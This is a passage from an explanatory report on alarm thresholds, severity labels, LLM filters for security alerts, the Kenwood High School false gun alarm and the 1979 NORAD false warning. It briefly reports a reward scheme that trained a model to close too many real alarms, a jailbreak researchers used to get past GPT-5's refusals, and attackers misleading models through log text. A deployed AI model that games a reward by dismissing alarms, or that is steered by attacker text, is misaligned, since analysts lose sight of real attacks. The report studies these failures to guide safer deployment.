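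The grid company cannot follow that advice. For 69% of its alarms to be real, it would have to raise the threshold to about 5.4, where it would catch 8% of attacks. When threats are this rare, every useful threshold produces mostly false alarms, so sorting the alarms by likelihood helps more.

Participants lost the same number of points for a miss as for a needless repair, so ignoring an amber warning that was 29% likely to be real was the right choice. But with two levels, amber warnings covered half of the faulty containers. If a miss were ten times as bad as a needless repair, ignoring most amber warnings would be a serious mistake. A site that adds a lower level should therefore pair it with a response that takes little effort, such as a brief check, and measure whether staff carry it out.

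### Where the benefit disappeared

Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from adding a middle alert level. Their student pilots steered with a joystick while a display warned them of aircraft that would pass too close. The middle level did not make them better at detecting conflicts. In the first experiment, it increased steering errors by about 7%. It also slowed responses when steering was hard, the condition in which Sorkin's participants had benefited. Wickens and Colcombe found similar drawbacks in a second experiment with a lower threshold. Colcombe also found that graded alerts did not make up for how much a lower threshold disrupted other tasks.

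The middle alarm level shown to the pilots may not have been a fair test of likelihood alarms. It meant that an aircraft would pass three or four miles away, but only aircraft passing within three miles counted as conflicts. The level therefore indicated how close the aircraft would come as well as how uncertain a conflict was, and the pilots had to work out how to respond.

A recent experiment suggests that extra alarm levels can hurt when the detector is very good. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026), 18 graduate students searched X-ray images of bags for knives, guns and other forbidden items, which appeared in 30% of the images. The detector classified 70%, 80% or 90% of the images correctly, with six students at each accuracy level. Each student worked with both a plain alarm ("danger" or "safe") and a graded one that added "warning" and "possible safe"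 for doubtful cases.

At 70% and 80%, the two alarms gave similar results. At 90%, the students' d′ was about 2.8 with the plain alarm and 1.9 with the graded one, which is worse than the 2.6 they would have scored by simply obeying the detector. Zhou suggests that the doubtful messages confused students when the detector was almost always right. With six students in the group, the size of the drop is very uncertain.

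Zhou recommends graded alarms for less accurate detectors, but accuracy did not differ significantly with those detectors. The recommendation is based mostly on interviews, in which students in the 70% condition said they wanted more information even if it slowed them down.

### Priority classes in process control

Industrial plants grade alarms by priority, which engineers usually base on how severe the consequences would be and how little time the operator has to prevent them. Priority doesn't show how likely the threat is, so the operator has to judge that separately. This works better in a plant than in a security operations centre because an accurate reading of abnormal pressure needs a response whatever caused it.

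The IChemE Safety Centre gives a target of about 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high priority. Emerson's version adds limits at which a plant should act, including more than 15% of alarms at high priority or fewer than 50% at low. These percentages count alarms that actually sound. exida's *Get your priorities (distribution) straight* quotes ISA-18.2's explanation that some alarms occur far more often than others, so the mix on the engineers' list will not match the mix the operator hears.

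At the target rate of one alarm in ten minutes, an operator on a 12-hour shift would hear 72 alarms, about four of them high priority. Many plants exceed that share. In a dissertation comparing one company's alarms with the standards, Hills found that high-priority alarms averaged five to six times the recommended limit, or roughly 20 a shift at the same alarm rate. According to Process Engineering's *Managing alarms to eliminate overload*, engineers at the Milford Haven refinery had set 87% of alarms to "high" before the 1994 explosion, so an operator who dealt with those first would still have faced nearly the whole list.

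Alarm priorities drift upwards for the same reason that thresholds drift downwards. An engineer who rates an alarm too low may be blamed for an accident, while rating it too high adds a little to someone else's workload. The IChemE Safety Centre says that too many high-priority alarms mean either that the plant is grossly unsafe or that people have assigned the wrong priorities. In that case it recommends reviewing the whole list, because changing priorities one alarm at a time can make matters worse.

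The share of alarms that are high-priority is also easy to manipulate. A plant with 20 high-priority alarms out of 100 could cut its share to 5% by adding 300 useless low-priority ones. The number of high-priority alarms per shift is harder to manipulate this way, so a plant should track both.

### Severity labels in security tools

Security tools commonly label alarms low, medium, high or critical. The person who writes a detection rule usually chooses the label based on how much damage the activity could do, without knowing the network where the rule will run. The label is therefore a poor guide to how likely the alarm is to be real. A database attack deserves a high severity rating anywhere, but at the company that sold drop tables, almost every alarm for one was false.

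Severity labels rate possible damage, so analysts who skim by severity are treating that rating as a measure of probability. A security team can correct this by adding its own figure next to the vendor's label, such as the share of that rule's alarms at the site that proved real over the past year. The figure will be zero for a rule that has never caught anything, but that is weak evidence about the rule's reliability if it has raised only 20 alarms.

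Vendors are likely to inflate these labels too, since they have little to gain by rating their own rules "low". A team can limit this by attaching a real consequence to each label. If a "critical" alarm wakes someone at night, people will argue about which rules deserve the label. HSE's principle that every alarm should have a defined response also gives a test for the number of levels. If staff do the same thing for "medium" and "high", the system has one level too many.

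### When a wrong probability is worse than none

A tool can also show the detector's score itself. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, argue that a score helps analysts only if the display connects it to how bad a miss or a false alarm would be. They ran two detection models on a public set of labelled network records and counted a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm, so the best cut-off was 1/11, or 9.1%.

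No analysts took part. Chowdhury and Tanvir represented each display by a fixed rule for when an analyst would escalate an alarm.

| Simulated display | Escalate at | Attacks missed, logistic regression | Attacks missed, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 50% | 23,693 | 27,400 |
| Raw score | 70% | 32,490 | 27,509 |
| Calibrated score with advice | 9.1% | 2,286 | 77 |

They conclude that a poorly matched display greatly increases misses. That holds for logistic regression, a simple statistical model, but for the random forest, which combines many decision trees, the raw score barely changed the number of misses and slightly lowered the total cost. Most of the improvement in the last row comes from the lower cut-off, and a plain alarm with a lower cut-off would have much the same effect. The advice included a rule to escalate any alarm scored between 45% and 55%, but the rule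 never made a difference because those scores were all above the 9.1% cut-off.

The simulation also assumed how analysts react to a displayed score, which needed to be measured. Chowdhury and Tanvir plan to test this in a trial with 25 students and 15 practitioners.

A wrong probability does harm when it changes what the operator does. Suppose the grid company's screen shows a raw score of 83% for a kind of alarm that turns out to be an attack once in 2,300 times. An analyst who believes the score might disconnect a substation at a cost of $50,000, although this would prevent an average loss of only about $1,700. Without the number, the analyst would probably phone the engineer first. Showing too low a probability is more dangerous, because an analyst who sees 3% on an alarm that has a 20% chance of being an attack may close it without looking.

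Operators can learn to correct for a score that is consistently too high if they soon find out which alarms were real. Nurses often find out quickly, but the grid company's analysts would see a real attack only about once in every 870 alarms. If the score ranks alarms correctly but its values are wrong, the screen should show the ranking without the percentages. If even the ranking is wrong at that site, it is better to show no score.

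A correct probability can mislead too. With calibrated scores, an alarm right at the grid company's threshold of 3.2 would show about 0.01%, and one at a score of 4 would show 0.3%. Both look negligible, although the company has decided that each is worth ten minutes of an analyst's time. The display needs to state the action along with the number, for example "1 in 330, check now". Sites could also train their staff with feedback on how often each alarm level is right, as the Berlin researchers did.

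Another option is to show the evidence and let the analyst judge. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that suggests which information to examine for each alarm and lists the evidence for and against each type of attack, without recommending an answer. Thirteen people who were not security analysts classified alarms 21% more accurately with it and took 24% less time. The assistant both suggested what to examine and withheld a recommendation, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two features.

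## Language models that check alarms before people see them

Some sites now put a second automatic check between the detector and the analyst. A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Gemini, reads an alarm, searches the logs for related activity, and then closes the alarm or passes it on to a person. Unlike a suppression rule, which applies the same test every time, the model can choose each search based on what the last one returned. If the model judges alarms accurately, the site can lower its threshold without overloading its staff. But people often don't review the alarms it closes, so analysts may never hear of a real attack that the model dismisses by mistake.

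### Misses at both stages

An attack reaches an analyst only if the detector raises an alarm and the model passes it on, so the share of attacks that reach an analyst is the detector's hit rate multiplied by the model's hit rate on the attacks the detector caught. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) measured both rates in a simulated company network modelled on what Google has published about its own. The detector caught 39 of 73 attacks (53%). A small Gemini model then closed every alarm for 17 of those 39 and passed on the other 22 (56%), so analysts saw 30% of all attacks. But the model also cut false alarms from 33 a day to 3.

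At a given threshold, a language model that filters alarms cannot catch attacks the detector missed, and it may close some real ones. It helps by allowing a lower threshold without sending analysts too many alarms. Without a model, the grid company's single analyst does best at a threshold of 3.2, examining 77% of attacks within the one-hour deadline. If the company adds a model that closes 90% of false alarms, the best threshold falls to 2.5, the detector catches 93% of attacks, and about 62 of its 621 daily alarms reach the analyst. The share of attacks the analyst examines in time then depends on how many the model closes by mistake.

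| Attacks the model closes | Attacks an analyst examines within an hour |
|---|---|
| none | 92% |
| 3% | 89% |
| 16% | 77% |
| 31% | 63% |
| 44% | 52% |

The company breaks even if the model closes the alarm for about one attack in six. If the model misses more than that, the company would do better to switch it off and raise the threshold again. The table assumes that the analyst recognises every attack. In practice people miss some targets, but they miss fewer when targets are less rare. The model would raise the share of real alarms in the queue from one in 6,700 to about one in 700, so its benefit could be somewhat larger than the table shows.

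### Five ways to investigate an alarm

Models can miss far more than one attack in six. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, built a test called ALERT-BENCH from four days of recorded logs that contain a multi-stage attack. Their sample has 1,247 alarms, 225 from the attack and 1,022 harmless. The model starts with only one alarm, can search the logs, and must either close the alarm or escalate it to an analyst. The researchers compared five common methods, all using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

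| Method | What the model does | Attack alarms missed |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | Runs up to three searches, then decides | 40% |
| Step by step | Chooses each search after seeing the last result | 52% |
| Majority vote | Investigates three times and takes the most common verdict | 54% |
| Self-review | Investigates, then criticises and revises its verdict | 51% |
| Checking questions | Investigates, then answers its own questions and revises | 70% |

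The simplest method did best, and the worst one processed more than six times as much text per alarm.

The step-by-step method did worse overall than the single-pass method largely because it ended up with no records more often. With the step-by-step method, the model closed 99% of attack alarms when none of its searches returned a record, and 30% when at least one did. An empty result doesn't rule out an attack, because the search may have covered the wrong machine or too short a period. Alarms with few related records may also be harder to judge. But on the 120 attack alarms where both methods found records, they escalated similar numbers, 85 with the single-pass method and 79 with the step-by-step method.

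In the test, closing an alarm after searches found nothing was correct 937 times and wrong 211 times. Attacks are much rarer at a real site, so almost every such closure there would be correct, and a review of past closures would probably not reveal the flaw in this practice.

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, also found that the models' verdicts depended heavily on searching the logs. They gave four models a vague alarm, "Suspicious behaviour", about a web server where an attacker was guessing passwords, and ran each model 100 times. With only a summary of the logs, no model ever called the activity malicious. When the models could search, they called it malicious in 81% to 100% of runs. They could also answer "uncertain", which leaves the alarm for a person. GPT-5-mini recognised the attack every time, but it answered "uncertain"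 in all 100 runs on harmless logs, so it would have saved no work. The other three closed the alarm in 52% to 89% of runs on harmless logs and in 4% or fewer of the runs on the attack. These figures measure consistency more than skill because every run used the same attack.

Asking the model to review its own work made its verdicts less accurate in ALERT-BENCH. Self-review corrected 16 verdicts and made 79 correct ones wrong. In 74 of these 95 changes, the model had found no new record and had only reinterpreted what it already had. Checking questions corrected 25 verdicts and made 132 correct ones wrong.

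The model also put no more effort into closing an alarm than into escalating it, even though an analyst can correct a needless escalation but may never see an alarm that was wrongly closed. With most of the methods, it found fewer useful records before closing an alarm than before escalating one.

The five methods missed different attacks, and together they caught 199 of the 225, or 88%. A site could therefore run all five and escalate an alarm whenever at least one method escalates it. In this test, that rule would have sent analysts 342 alarms, 143 of them harmless.

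### Demanding more evidence to close than to escalate

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system called AIDA, which divides the work among three instances of the model. The first searches the logs and proposes a verdict with its evidence. The second receives the verdict and the evidence, but not the reasoning behind them, and looks for contradictions and gaps. The third decides whether to escalate or close the alarm. It needs concrete evidence of an attack to escalate, and it can close the alarm only if there is positive evidence of a harmless cause or the search was thorough enough to justify closing. If an important piece of evidence is missing, it can order another round of searches.

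On the same 1,247 alarms, AIDA, also using GPT-4.1, missed 7 of the 225 attack alarms (3.1%) and escalated 18.4% of all alarms to people. It ran about twice as many searches before closing an alarm as before escalating one.

AIDA passed on 18.4% of the alarms largely because attacks made up 18% of the sample. It escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless alarms, or 1.2%. If it did as well at the grid company, the company could lower its threshold to 2, and the analyst would receive about 27 of the 2,275 daily alarms. About 95% of attacks would reach the analyst, but only one in 280 of the alarms the analyst received would be real.

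The benchmark is weak evidence that AIDA would do as well elsewhere, because it mostly tests whether a system can recognise web scanning. Two rules about bad web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alarms in the sample, and none about harmless activity. A filter that escalated every alarm from those two rules and closed the rest would have done better than AIDA, missing 2% of the attack alarms and passing on no false ones, though a site would not know in advance which two rules to trust. AIDA missed four of the five other attack alarms, including one of the two about an attacker gaining administrator rights.

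A second set of recorded logs from the same family of data contained more varied attacks, including password cracking and data theft. AIDA missed one of the 20 attack alarms in this set. It had searched for a web address that appeared only once in a long scan, so it found only the original alarm, and all three instances reached the same verdict from this incomplete evidence.

The two reviewing instances contributed less than the design suggests. On a subset of 300 alarms, the first instance alone caught 50 of 54 attack alarms and escalated five harmless ones. The full system also caught 50 and escalated only one harmless alarm, but it processed over five times as much text. In the main test, the third instance overturned 31 verdicts, all on false alarms. The reviewers therefore saved analysts some work, but the system caught attacks because of how the first instance investigated.

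The choice of model mattered more. When the researchers ran AIDA on five freely available models, the share of attack alarms caught ranged from 9% to 100%. The model that caught them all, Gemma4 31B, was wrong in more than a third of its escalations. The small Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1 and beat models many times its size. A site that changes its filter's model therefore needs to retest the filter.

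AIDA took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents per alarm. At the Illinois centre, where people had to deal with about 13,800 alarms a day, it would cost roughly $1,500 a day, about as much as keeping one analyst on duty around the clock.

### Limiting what the model may close

Canale's simulation follows an attack through the whole chain, from raw events to the analyst. It covers 200 employees, about 415,000 events a day and 26 types of attack. Canale counted an attack as lost only if the model closed every alarm about it. Two Gemini models closed about 90% of the false alarms they saw and lost 31% to 44% of the attacks. The much newer Gemini 4, run at low reasoning effort, lost 31%, which is still nearly twice the grid company's break-even rate.

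Canale then limited which alarms the model could close. A fixed policy sends rare, severe signals and every alarm with a risk score of 0.9 or more straight to analysts. The model may close the others only if it labels them benign with a stated confidence of at least 0.9. Canale also used a better detector, which combines weak signals about linked people, devices and accounts.

This detector caught 127 of 209 attacks (61%), with 17.8 false alarms a day. Under the policy, 102 of the 127 reached analysts regardless of the model's output. The other 25 depended on Gemini 4's output, and all of them reached analysts, while false alarms fell to 5.8 a day. In three new simulated periods, Gemini 4 filtered out 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on its output, and 57% of all attacks reached analysts.

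Canale found that only 17% of attacks reached analysts when their types had not been used to tune the detection rules, compared with 88% for familiar types. Most of that loss happened before the language model checked any alarms, and a filter placed after the detector cannot recover attacks that raised no alarm. In a separate test of a similar detector without a language model, the hit rate fell from 97% on familiar types to 30% on new ones.

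The grid company could adopt the same kind of policy by sending every alarm scored 4 or more straight to its analyst. Three alarms a day score that high, and they cover half of all attacks. With a model that closes 31% of the attacks it checks, the analyst would then examine 79% of attacks in time, up from 63% and slightly more than with no model. This assumes the model is equally likely to close high-scoring and low-scoring attacks.

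The policy worked mainly because it relied on the detector's risk score. The model's stated confidence was a poor safeguard. Canale also trained a smaller model for the task, and it stated a confidence of 0.9 for all its answers, so the confidence limit never blocked any of them. One version missed 15 of the 25 attacks it decided on.

Training can also teach a model to close too many alarms. Canale used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The model earned 1 point for closing a false alarm and nothing for passing it on. It lost 1 point for closing a real alarm and earned half a point for passing it on. If an alarm has probability p of being an attack, closing it earns 1 − 2p points on average and passing it on earns p/2, so closing scores higher whenever p is below 40%. By the cost rule, this reward makes a missed attack only 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

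After each of the six training runs, the model closed between 43% and 86% of alarms about unfamiliar types of attack, up from 36% before training. Canale thinks the reward is a likely cause but could not test this directly, and a fivefold penalty for closing alarms about real attacks gave mixed results. Anyone who buys a trained filter should ask how heavily its training weighted missed attacks against false alarms.

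Raising the threshold may be a cheaper alternative to adding a language model. In another of Canale's results, from a simpler set of simulated periods, the same kind of detector caught 65% of attacks without a language model, at a threshold high enough to allow only one false alarm a day. Before paying for a model, a site should find out how many attacks its detector would catch with the threshold raised to give the same alarm load.

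The simulation is also a favourable setting, because every system keeps complete logs and 200 people face about 49 attacks a day. Attackers can mislead the model because they write some of the text it reads.

### High scores on small tests

Some tests have produced much better results. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) tested models on 135 alarms, 55 real and 80 false, as part of a benchmark called SIABench, described in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*. GPT-5 correctly classified 98% of the alarms in one set and 97% in the other, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet correctly classified 96% and 89%.

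The gap with ALERT-BENCH probably exists mainly because SIABench gives the model the recorded network traffic behind each alarm, so the model cannot look in the wrong place or conclude that an alarm is false because a search found nothing. Newer models account for some of the gap too, since the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini scored only 75% and 51% on the same alarms. The mix of alarms also matters, because about four in ten were real and the false ones came from traffic that the datasets label as harmless, without the local oddities that cause most benign triggers.

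The tests also included few real attacks. The second set contained only five, and both leading models missed one. GPT-5 caught 52 of 55 across both sets, which is consistent with a true hit rate anywhere from 85% to 98%. Near 85%, it would barely be worth using at the grid company.

GPT-5 also stopped with policy-violation errors until the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety rules. A company should not depend on jailbreaks, so it needs to send a person any alarm that the model refuses to analyse.

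*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes an even smaller test, in which a model made no mistakes on six invented alarms, four of which represented real attacks. The survey concludes that such a model can reduce missed detections, but a model that catches four attacks out of four could still have a true hit rate as low as 40%.

*CORTEX* (2025) is closer to practice, because its data include investigation workflows from working security centres in more than ten scenarios. Several cooperating models produced substantially fewer false positives than a single model. That result compares AI systems with each other and does not show how working analysts would do with either setup.

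### What practitioners report

None of these studies gave a filter to working analysts and counted the attacks they stopped with and without it. Such a trial would have to run for a long time or use staged attacks, because real ones are rare. The closest evidence is in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026), which reports interviews held between January 2025 and April 2026 with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations. All had used language models, and they included analysts, engineers, managers and people who test defences by attacking them.

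Most wanted a model to assist analysts rather than decide alone. One security chief, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, had already deployed a model to triage "impossible travel" alarms, the kind that participants judged in Layman and Roden's experiment. But an analyst who tried a model for triage found it too generic for customers' systems, and a manager described one that kept flagging the nightly backup as data theft because it had no information about the company's routine.

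Thurner and colleagues also cite a ten-month record of 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at one centre asked language models. The analysts mostly wanted help understanding what they were looking at, and rarely left important decisions to the models.

The practitioners' main worry had moved from false alarms to misses. One said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." They rated over-reliance on the model as the most serious risk. A manager said it might develop when the model does well for a while, someone skips a review because that is easier, and skipping becomes a habit. A majority thought a model should lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to a person. These are opinions, many about systems the speakers had not used, and people interested in language models were more likely to volunteer. But the worry about misses fits the ALERT-BENCH results, where every common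 method failed mainly by closing alarms about real attacks.

### Rules for closing alarms automatically

Before the model reviews any alarms, a site should decide which ones the model may close, based on the type of alarm and the detector's score. Good candidates are alarms where a miss would do limited damage, or where a real attack would almost certainly set off other alarms. The grid company might let the model close alarms about office laptops but never those about substation controls.

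The model should close an alarm of a permitted type only if it can name a harmless cause that someone else could verify, such as an approved change or the company's own network scanner. If its searches fail or find nothing, it should pass the alarm to a person. A written rule is cheaper and more predictable than a model when the harmless cause is always the same, as with the security firms that test the Illinois centre at its request. The model could move doubtful alarms to the back of the queue, where an analyst can still reach them on a quiet day.

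Staff also need to check a sample of the closed alarms, but a random sample will reveal few missed attacks. With a threshold of 2.5, the grid company's model would close about 560 alarms a day. If it wrongly closed the alarms for 31% of attacks, it would miss about 11 attacks a year. An analyst who spent more than three hours a day rechecking 20 of the closed alarms at random would find one of those attacks about every two and a half years.

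Random checks are more useful for testing the model's reasons than for measuring misses. A reviewer can see whether the logs support the harmless cause the model gave, and an unsupported reason is a warning sign even when the alarm was false. To measure misses, the company should feed staged attacks through the filter without marking them. If the model passes 18 in a row on to people, the company can be about 95% confident that it closes fewer than 16% of attacks of that kind. At 16%, the filter stops being worth having.

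One security chief in the interviews asked, "If an LLM makes a mistake, who is responsible?" and listed the analyst, the manager, the security chief and the vendor as candidates. The analyst is the worst choice, because an analyst cannot answer for an alarm that never reached the queue. Whoever approves the list of alarms that the model may close should be responsible, and needs the authority to shorten the list at once. They also need a record of every closure, including the searches the model ran, the evidence it cited and the model's version, so that after a missed attack they can find other alarms it closed for the same reason.

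## Who checks the alarm and who may act on it

An alarm threshold can be judged only together with the response the alarm triggers. A school can tolerate thousands of false alarms for each real gun if its gun detector only prompts someone to glance at a picture, but even a few may be too many if each alarm brings armed police. The threshold sets only how much evidence is enough for someone to look. The school must also decide how much evidence each stronger response needs, who may order it, and how to call it off when the alarm proves false.

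### A ladder of responses

Suppose a detector scans a school's camera feeds for guns. Once the school has decided how bad each response would be if there were no gun, the cost rule gives the probability of a real gun above which that response is worthwhile. The table uses invented values, with one wasted look counted as 1 and an unanswered real gun as a million. The times for the look and the armed stop match the Kenwood High School case below, and the other times are guesses.

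| Response | Time | Harm if there is no gun | Chance of a real gun needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer looks at the image | 1 to 2 minutes | 1 | 1 in a million |
| A reviewer opens other cameras or phones someone with a view | 3 minutes | 5 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Staff keep pupils indoors | 10 minutes or more | 10,000 | 1% |
| Armed officers stop the person | 6 minutes to arrive | 1,000,000 | 50% |

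A needless armed stop counts as heavily as an unanswered gun because either can end in a death. A school that thought a needless stop only a tenth as bad as an unanswered gun would need a 9% chance that the gun was real to justify a stop.

The cost rule compares a response with doing nothing, but a school can usually check first. Let F be the harm of a needless armed stop, and D the extra harm that the delay for a check does if the gun is real. If the chance of a real gun is p, stopping the person at once causes an average harm of (1 − p) × F. Checking first causes p × D, ignoring the reviewer's time and assuming that the check settles the question. Acting at once is better only if

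p > F / (F + D)

This is the cost rule, with the harm of a delay replacing the harm of a miss. If a two-minute delay is a tenth as bad as a needless armed stop, police should act without a check only when the chance of a real gun is above 91%. If people have already heard shots, the harm of a delay is very large and the chance of a real gun is close to 100%, so nobody should wait for a check.

Officers can also head to the scene while the check is under way, which removes most of the delay. This is safe only if they know the alarm is unconfirmed and can be called off before they reach the person.

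### Kenwood High School

Omnilert, a company in Virginia, sells software that searches footage from existing security cameras for objects that look like guns. The company's staff review any alarm that reaches a set threshold before passing it to the school (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). At Baltimore County Public Schools in Maryland, which introduced the system in 2023, the district's safety staff review the alarm again and either validate it, which brings the police, or cancel it.

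Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education reported in November 2025 that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alarms that reached the district over two years, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. At those rates, out of 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 would reach the district and fewer than four would require a call to the police.

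Plaintiffs suing the company say that more than 99% of the alarms were false. Matthews notes that some involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so they were more like benign triggers than errors. Still, the share of alarms that were true, less than 1% by the plaintiffs' account, matters most to anyone deciding whether to send armed officers. To justify an armed stop on every alarm that reached the district, without a review, officials would have to believe that a two-minute delay in responding to a real threat was at least 99 times as bad as a needless stop.

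On 20 October 2025, the detector raised an alarm about Taki Allen, a 16-year-old holding a bag of Doritos outside Kenwood High School. Allen and three friends were waiting for a ride home after football practice. The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), except those the table marks as the students' version. Those come from the students' legal complaint, which Winer (2026) summarises in *Police drew guns on teens eating Doritos*.

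| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends the alarm for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety managers and a police department official review the image and cancel the alarm |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alarm to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 (complaint) | Officers are on their way to a "report of a suspicious person with a weapon" |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

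The review took no more than two minutes and reached the right answer. Police still arrived 17 minutes after the cancellation.

According to The Banner, a Baltimore news organisation, 15 people received the alarm, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The cancellation came as a separate text message, and the inspector general's report found that zooming in on a phone could cause someone to overlook it. The principal told investigators that they noticed the cancellation only after police said officers had cleared the school grounds.

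The students go further than the inspector general. They allege that the link in the first message led to a page showing that the alarm had been cancelled, and that at least ten police employees had received both the alarm and its cancellation. Simpson (2026) reports in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* that the students say the officers who came had not seen the cancellation. Both claims could be true, because the cancellation could have reached the department but not its patrol cars.

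The complaint also says that eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. They ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them for at least six minutes and searched them, although the image showed only one of them with the supposed gun. No court has ruled on these allegations. Raw Story's *Cops swarmed teens with guns drawn after AI mistook Doritos* (2026) reports that one officer allegedly thanked the teenagers "for not running away".

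A higher threshold could have prevented the alarm, but it would also have missed real guns that scored below it. According to the complaint, the software gave this image a 90% probability of being a gun. If its scores were calibrated, nine in ten alarms with that score would have been real. Fewer than 1% of the alarms that reached the district needed police, so calibration seems unlikely unless nearly all of those alarms scored far lower.

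The main failure came after the review. The complaint says the school's officer told the principal that the object "looks like a blue gun", and that the principal replied, "Right, but maybe not." They were looking at a screenshot of the video that the reviewers had already checked. The alarm then reached the precinct as a report from a school official, which sounds like independent evidence. The chance of a real gun had not risen since the reviewers cancelled the alarm, yet the response had escalated to the highest level.

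Baltimore County schools had a protocol for reviewing alarms, and the review worked, although the complaint quoted in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026) charges that the district had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". The principal and others were sent the alarm only for their awareness, but nothing stopped them from treating it as a reason to call the police.

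### Making a cancellation count

The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alarms, hold training twice a year, and have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alarm in the same format. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had already retrained administrators. Training is probably the weakest remedy. Investigators were told that principals had been trained before the system went live, but could not confirm this because the district provided no attendance records.

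In *Omnilert*, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, proposes stronger barriers. Cancellations would go automatically into the police dispatch system, and dispatchers would have to check an alarm's status before sending anyone. Officers would be told when a call had started with an AI alarm, and overriding a cancellation would require the agreement of the designated reviewers. The lawyers represent one side, but these measures fit the known sequence of events. A dispatcher who saw the 7:06 cancellation at 7:21 could have asked about it before sending a car.

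The override rule needs an exception for direct sightings, because reviewers can mistakenly cancel an alarm about a real threat. A principal who sees a gun through a window should phone the police at once. That sighting is new evidence, unlike a second look at the same image. A dispatcher can tell which one a caller is reporting by asking, "Did you see this yourself, or in the alarm image?"

The students sued Omnilert, the county, its school board, and individual school and police officials on 17 November 2026. They want damages and a court order barring the use of the system until the district has adequate procedures for verifying alarms and passing on cancellations. Eberhart (2026), in *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*, treats the case as a test of whether a vendor must answer in court for its detector's mistakes. Omnilert has maintained that its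 system worked as designed, because it detected a possible threat and passed it to people for review. That defence covers the software's task, but not whether the company's reviewers should have stopped the alarm or whether its messages made a cancellation too easy to miss.

### Guns found and guns missed

Other schools have found real guns with detectors and searches. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, reports that one district's AI system identified six firearms. Keeping six guns away from pupils could justify many wasted checks, but to judge whether the threshold is right, a buyer would also need to know how many alarms the system raised, what staff did about them and how many guns it missed.

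In September 2026, staff found a loaded gun in a 17-year-old's bag during entrance screening at a school in Queens, according to ABC7 New York's *NYC revamps school security alerts amid gun incidents at 2 schools* (2026). Screening at a door has an advantage over cameras because the pupil is standing in front of someone who can look in the bag. A false alarm delays the pupil by a minute or two and causes some embarrassment. When a camera flags someone at a distance, staff may have no similarly gentle way to check, so they may call the police.

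Searches also miss guns. In October 2026, a student brought a loaded gun into Kalamazoo Central High School in Michigan. McNeill (2026), in *KPS holds first meeting since Kalamazoo Central High School student got into school with a gun*, reports that the superintendent watched the video and said the detector did not go off. After a tip, a police officer searched the bag and did not find the weapon. The superintendent's account contradicts the police report, according to Escalante and White (2026), in *Kalamazoo Public Schools*. The remedy depends on whether the detector went off. If it did not, its settings or design may need to change. If it did and the student still got through, a lower threshold would only add alarms for staff to mishandle.

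Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over an alleged miss. According to Matthews, a student injured in the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville says the system was running but did not identify the handgun before the shooting began. A 16-year-old girl died. The suit, which no court has decided, alleges that the company did not properly disclose the limits set by camera position, lighting, distance and how much of a weapon is visible. At any threshold, the system will miss a gun that is under a coat or out of a camera's view.

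Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania abandoned its weapons detector before putting it into real use. The system, CurvePoint's Wi-AI, measures how people and the things they carry disturb Wi-Fi signals. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that it confused weapons with binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, but the superintendent said the result was "not near 95%". CurvePoint's chief executive called the school a test site and blamed environmental conditions for the unreliable results.

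Even 95% would have been too low a target. If 2,000 pupils arrive and the detector is wrong about 5% of those without weapons, it raises 100 false alarms before lessons begin. At three minutes a bag, staff would spend five hours searching. Hempfield had kept its older walk-through detector, and the district will get its money back because the trial never became a full deployment. Other buyers could ask for the same terms, which make it easier to reject a detector after testing it on site.

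### Missile warnings

Missile warning systems can lead to the most dangerous response of any warning system, and they leave very little time to decide on it. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast can land in about ten minutes, and one from another continent in about thirty. The American system of 1979 had three levels of conference. Officers first met to evaluate a possible threat, then brought in more senior commanders if they still had doubts. The president joined only at the highest level.

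*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), a report by Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater to the Senate Armed Services Committee, describes the system's failures. In the 18 months to June 1980, officers held 147 conferences to evaluate possible threats. A few reached the second level, and none reached the third. The low first threshold was tolerable because crossing it led only to a telephone conference.

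On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence command (NORAD) and other command centres showed a large Soviet attack. Data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers contacted the radar stations and checked the satellite data, which showed no launches, and established within minutes that the warning was false. By then, fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command plane had taken off, though the president was not on board. NORAD later built a separate site for tests, which removed that cause of false warnings.

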